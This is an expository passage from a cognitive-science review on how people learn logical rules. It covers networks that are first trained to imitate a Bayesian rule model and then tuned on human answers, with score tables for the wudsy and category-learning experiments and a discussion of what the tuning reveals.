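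A language model could use logical operations to label objects even if its explanations don't reflect them. According to the Brown paper, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found mechanisms in language models that turn specific items into abstract variables, work out a rule over those variables and apply it to new cases. A Bayesian rule model with lambda expressions also needs variables, but finding variables in a network doesn't show which logical connectives it has.

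The Brown researchers designed a test for one connective, xor. They planned to train a language model's internal activity to line up with two diagrams of "yellow xor circle" and see which matched better. One diagram treats xor as a single operation, and the other builds it from "and", "or" and "not". The paper has no results for this test.

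## Networks that start from the Bayesian model and are then trained on people

Loo and colleagues found that language models predict people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian rule model, but nobody knows exactly which logical operations the language models had before any tuning. Lake and colleagues avoid this problem by training a network from scratch. The network first learns to imitate a Bayesian rule model and then learns from people's answers. Because they know what the network learned in the first stage, any change in the second stage is a clue to what the Bayesian model gets wrong about people.

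### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the researchers draw a rule at random from the Bayesian model's prior, generate objects and label them by the rule. The network receives some of the labelled objects, but not the rule, and predicts the labels of others. Each such exercise is an episode with its own rule.

This teaches the network to make Bayesian predictions without anyone having to compute a posterior. Take the earlier example in which a red triangle and a red circle are wudsy and a blue square isn't. Among all the episodes with these examples, the hidden rule is "red" in three-quarters and "red or triangle" in the rest, because those are the posterior probabilities. A blue triangle is therefore wudsy in a quarter of them. If the network gives it a probability q of being wudsy, the average penalty is

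−[0.25 × log q + 0.75 × log(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q is 0.25, the Bayesian answer.

For the wudsy experiment, the network was trained on 200,000 episodes. The rules in these episodes came from the best library in Piantadosi and colleagues' comparison, one that includes "exists", "forall" and "one or fewer". The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but it has only 30 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma-7B. Its parameters stay fixed when it is given examples of a new rule, so it learns the rule only by processing those examples.

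In the second stage, the network is trained to predict people's answers instead of the correct labels. It receives the labelled sets that a participant had seen and predicts which objects in the next set the participant called wudsy. As in 2016, one list per rule was used for fitting and the other for testing. The researchers set aside the fitting lists for 11 rules and kept the version of the network that best predicted people's answers on those lists. The network could therefore stay close to the Bayesian model or move far from it, depending on what predicted people's answers best.

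### Scores on the wudsy data

The last column of the table converts each score into the geometric mean probability of a person's answer, assuming about 180,000 answers.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule model, fitted to people | −79,023 | 64% |
| Network, imitation only | −77,250 | 65% |
| Network, human answers only | −106,926 | 55% |
| Network, both stages | −69,424 | 68% |

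The network trained in both stages beats the Bayesian model by about 9,600 points on the measure that Piantadosi and colleagues chose for their challenge. Without the first stage, the network does little better than chance, so the human answers alone were not enough for it to learn the task.

The second stage did not make the network better at finding the rules, since the imitation-only network and the final one were both correct 69% of the time. Over the last eight sets of each list, the correlation between the network's predictions and the share of people who said "yes" rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, while the typical error fell from 21 to 19 percentage points. Late in the lists, the imitation-only network already matched most of the pattern in people's answers, and training on human answers mainly corrected how confident its predictions were.

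The test lists mostly use rules that also appeared in the second stage. To check whether the gain extends to new rules, Lake and colleagues looked separately at the 11 rules whose fitting lists they had set aside. Across five training runs, the second stage improved the score on these rules by 482 to 618 points. If the overall gain were spread evenly across all the rules, these 11 would account for about 800 points, so most of the improvement carried over. The test is not entirely independent of training, because the researchers used people's answers to the same 11 rules to decide when to stop. Some of the 11 may also closely resemble rules in the training data.

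### What the network learned from people

To interpret the network, Lake and colleagues approximated its predictions with a weighted average of a few rules from the original grammar, plus some random guessing. They tested this method on 792 artificial lists that followed known, fairly simple rules. For the imitation-only network, the correct rule received more weight than any other rule in the test 99.2% of the time.

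After the second stage, the best-fitting rules were simpler, with 2.2 fewer function calls on average. A function call is one use of an operation, such as checking whether x is blue or applying a quantifier. Single-feature rules became more common, as did the trivial rules "true of everything" and "true of nothing", while quantified rules became less common. The network's internal activity changed in a similar way. Before the second stage, it largely separated lists with Boolean rules from lists with quantified rules. Afterward, the two groups were closer together and less distinct.

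The same shift appears in individual rules. When the rule was "largest blue object in the set", some people accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest, and the final network gave more weight to plain "blue" than the imitation-only network did. This fits Piantadosi and colleagues' suggestion that people often settle for a Boolean rule that is nearly right, and the prior's preference for short rules was apparently too weak to capture this.

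The increase in trivial rules is harder to interpret. It seems to contradict the best Boolean grammar that Piantadosi and colleagues fitted, which gave trivial rules a very low prior probability. But some of the increase may reflect guessing rather than a belief that everything, or nothing, is wudsy. If people have no idea what the rule is and say "yes" to 30% of objects at random, the approximation's guessing term can't describe them by itself, because it assumes that guesses are "yes" half the time. A mixture of 30% "true of everything" and 70% "true of nothing" describes them exactly.

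For "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if", the share of lists changed by less than 0.001. One list out of 792 is more than that, so the net change was zero. The second stage thus provides no evidence that people use "if and only if" less readily than the network's prior assumed. The measure is coarse, though, because after 24 labelled sets the evidence for a simple Boolean rule is so strong that learners with quite different priors would agree on it. The same analysis after three or four sets would better test which connectives people favour.

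For the rule "largest blue object", fewer people accepted the blue objects in the smallest sets, and the final network also predicts this better than the imitation-only network. If a set has only one blue object, the grammar counts it as the largest by default. People may hesitate because "largest" suggests a comparison. Lake and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about how the quantifier applies to small sets, but they show it for just one rule.

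### Younger and older adults

The second stage can also capture differences between groups. To model how people learn Shepard's types of category, Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate Rational Rules and then tuned it on data from an experiment by Badham, Sanborn and Maylor. In it, 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87 learned types I to IV over up to six blocks of 16 trials. Earlier examples did not stay on the screen, so memory mattered more than in the wudsy experiment. During tuning, the network also learned a list of numbers for each block and each age group, which it used to adjust its predictions.

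The final network scored −5,261 on participants whose data were not used in the tuning, compared with −5,554 for Rational Rules, −5,601 for the network trained only by imitation and −5,925 for the network trained only on human answers. It reproduces the difference between the age groups but overestimates the accuracy of both. Its accuracy is 86.9% with the younger setting, compared with 78.6% for younger participants, and 77.7% with the older setting, compared with 65.9% for older participants.

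At the end of the first block, a single-feature rule best described the imitation-only network's answers for 2% of the categories tested. Tuning raised this to 17% with the younger setting and 5% with the older one. Lake and colleagues conclude that both groups favour single-feature rules more than Rational Rules does, and that younger people find them much sooner. The smaller rise with the older setting is weak evidence that older adults prefer complicated rules. Their answers were less accurate, and if they were also less consistent, tuning on them would have changed the network less.

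Most of the benefit of tuning carried over from one experiment to another. The network tuned on a study by Lewandowsky scored −5,331 on Badham and colleagues' participants, compared with −5,299 when tuned on those participants' own study and −5,566 with imitation alone. Tuning on the different study therefore gave nearly 90% of the gain from tuning on the same one.

### Why did a prior that nobody fitted do better?

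On the wudsy data, the imitation-only network beats the Bayesian model by 1,773 points. This is puzzling, because the Bayesian model had 41 parameters fitted to people, while the network had not yet trained on any human answers. Lake and colleagues had also simplified the prior by giving the grammar's expansions equal probabilities, except that they made non-trivial rules and single features five times as likely as they would otherwise have been.

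If the fitted probabilities measured how natural each primitive is for people, replacing them with nearly equal ones should have made the predictions worse. But the two models also differ in other ways:

| | Fitted Bayesian model | Imitation-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of primitives | fitted to people | nearly equal |
| Labels in the examples | about half assumed random | assumed always correct |
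| Older examples | count less | count equally |
| Slips when answering | same setting as label noise | separate lapse rate |
| Method of calculation | pool of saved rules | trained network |

The lapse rate is the share of answers that people give at random. With a lapse rate of λ, the predicted probability of "yes" is

(1 − λ) × (network's prediction) + λ/2

In Piantadosi and colleagues' published equations, one noise parameter sets both how much the learner trusts the labels and how reliably people answer according to their rule. If participants sometimes click the wrong object, the model can fit these errors only by also making the learner trust the labels less. The other parameters, including the probabilities of the primitives, then have to compensate. A separate lapse rate removes this problem, but Lake and colleagues took the Bayesian model's score directly from the 2016 paper, so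 that score was computed without one.

Imitation alone doesn't seem to improve predictions. In the number game and the Shepard task, the imitation-only network scored slightly below the Bayesian model, by 103 and 47 points. In both tasks, the network had imitated essentially the same model it was compared with. In the wudsy task, it had imitated a different version, which suggests that the changes to the model matter more than the use of a network.

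Imperfect imitation could still have helped in the wudsy task, because its space of rules is much larger. The network never practised on a rule equivalent to "largest blue object", and when tested on that rule it still gave some weight to "blue" after 22 sets, despite the counterexamples. It behaved as if it tolerated mistakes, although its training contained none. Similarly, people may make the same errors because they never think of the right rule.

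In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) gave a small network the prior of Rational Rules by training it on 10,000 rules sampled from that prior. The network learns each new category by slightly adjusting its parameters. On Medin and Schaffer's categories, its predictions had an R² of 0.95 with people's answers, compared with 0.98 for Rational Rules. Without this training, the network gave every object a 52% chance of being in category A, so its R² was 0.

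The network predicted people's answers much less well when they had to notice that features 3 and 4 always matched in one category and always differed in the other. For answers at the end of training, its R² was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for Rational Rules. Marinescu and colleagues think this is because the rule has a low prior probability, so the network had been trained on few rules like it. Even an R² of 0.56 overstates how well the network matched people on new objects, because it includes the training objects, which the network classified correctly. On all eight new objects, the network favoured the opposite category from people. For example, people put the object 0000 in category A 66% of the time, while the network predicted 14%.

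A network that imitates the Bayesian model poorly on rare rules is therefore likely to match people better when they also miss the rule, as they often did in the wudsy experiment, and worse when they find it.

The network's own biases may also determine how it handles cases that its training did not cover. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of work that all suggest a built-in bias towards simple Boolean functions. Carcassi and Szymanik measured a related effect in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*. They trained small networks, without any Bayesian stage, on each of the 65,536 categories that four two-valued features allow. They compared how hard each category was to learn with the length of its shortest formula in each of 358 libraries.

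Categories with longer formulas were harder for the networks whichever library the researchers used, but the rank correlation between formula length and difficulty ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. It dropped sharply for libraries with xor or "if and only if", which give short formulas to categories that are hard for networks to learn. A plain network can therefore look like a Bayesian learner whose library lacks these two connectives. If people do have one of them as a readily available primitive, categories built on it are good for telling the two kinds of learner apart. But a built-in bias can't fully explain the wudsy result, because the network trained only on human answers had the same design and did badly.

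The network may also have an advantage because, for about two-thirds of the objects, it predicts a person's answer using their answers to earlier objects in the same set. But Piantadosi and colleagues' formula scores all the answers to a set together, so it can use much of the same information. In both models, if someone has just called one blue object wudsy, the rule "blue" becomes a better explanation of their other answers.

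### Reading the fitted probabilities

This does not show that people find all primitives equally natural. The two probabilities that Lake and colleagues raised by hand also matter a great deal, because they help determine how strongly the prior favours short rules. But the result is another reason not to treat a fitted probability as a measurement of someone's mind. The probabilities fitted in 2016 were the ones that worked best with one particular treatment of noise, memory and search, and others might have fitted best with a different treatment.

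The number game allows a more direct check because its Bayesian model is simple enough to tune like a network. Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior probability for each of the model's 5,084 hypotheses, but the held-out score fell slightly, from −31,333 with the original prior to −31,419. When they also tuned how strongly each hypothesis predicted each number, the score rose to −28,737. The final network scored −28,158. In this task, adjusting the prior alone could not correct the model's main faults.

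Researchers could settle the question for the wudsy data by training one network to imitate the 2016 model exactly as fitted, and others to imitate versions that each change one setting. If equal probabilities still did as well with all else held constant, we would learn little about people from the fitted probabilities. Lake and colleagues propose a related comparison, in which networks imitate competing Bayesian models and are then tuned identically on human answers. This could also help compare libraries, although enough tuning might erase the differences between them.

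### From prediction to explanation

The final network predicts people better than any of the 21 Bayesian models in the 2016 paper, but its 30 million parameters don't explain how people learn rules. Lake and colleagues' method for interpreting the network can only find rules that can be written in the original grammar. If people had used an operation outside that grammar, such as "most", the method would describe it as a mixture of other rules. They acknowledge that they may have missed new hypotheses or departures from Bayesian inference.

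The network is more useful for finding what to add to the Bayesian model. The hesitation about small sets, for instance, suggests a version of "larger than every other object" that requires at least one other object. Researchers could add this primitive to the library and repeat both stages. If the primitive captures how people think, the imitation-only network should predict people's judgments about small sets better, and the second stage should have less to correct.

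Lake and colleagues do not offer the two stages as a theory of development, because children don't begin as near-perfect imitations of a Bayesian model and then adapt to the answers of adults. For a developmental model, the researchers suggest starting a network with structure that is plausibly innate and then training it on a child's experience, such as video from a camera worn on the child's head.
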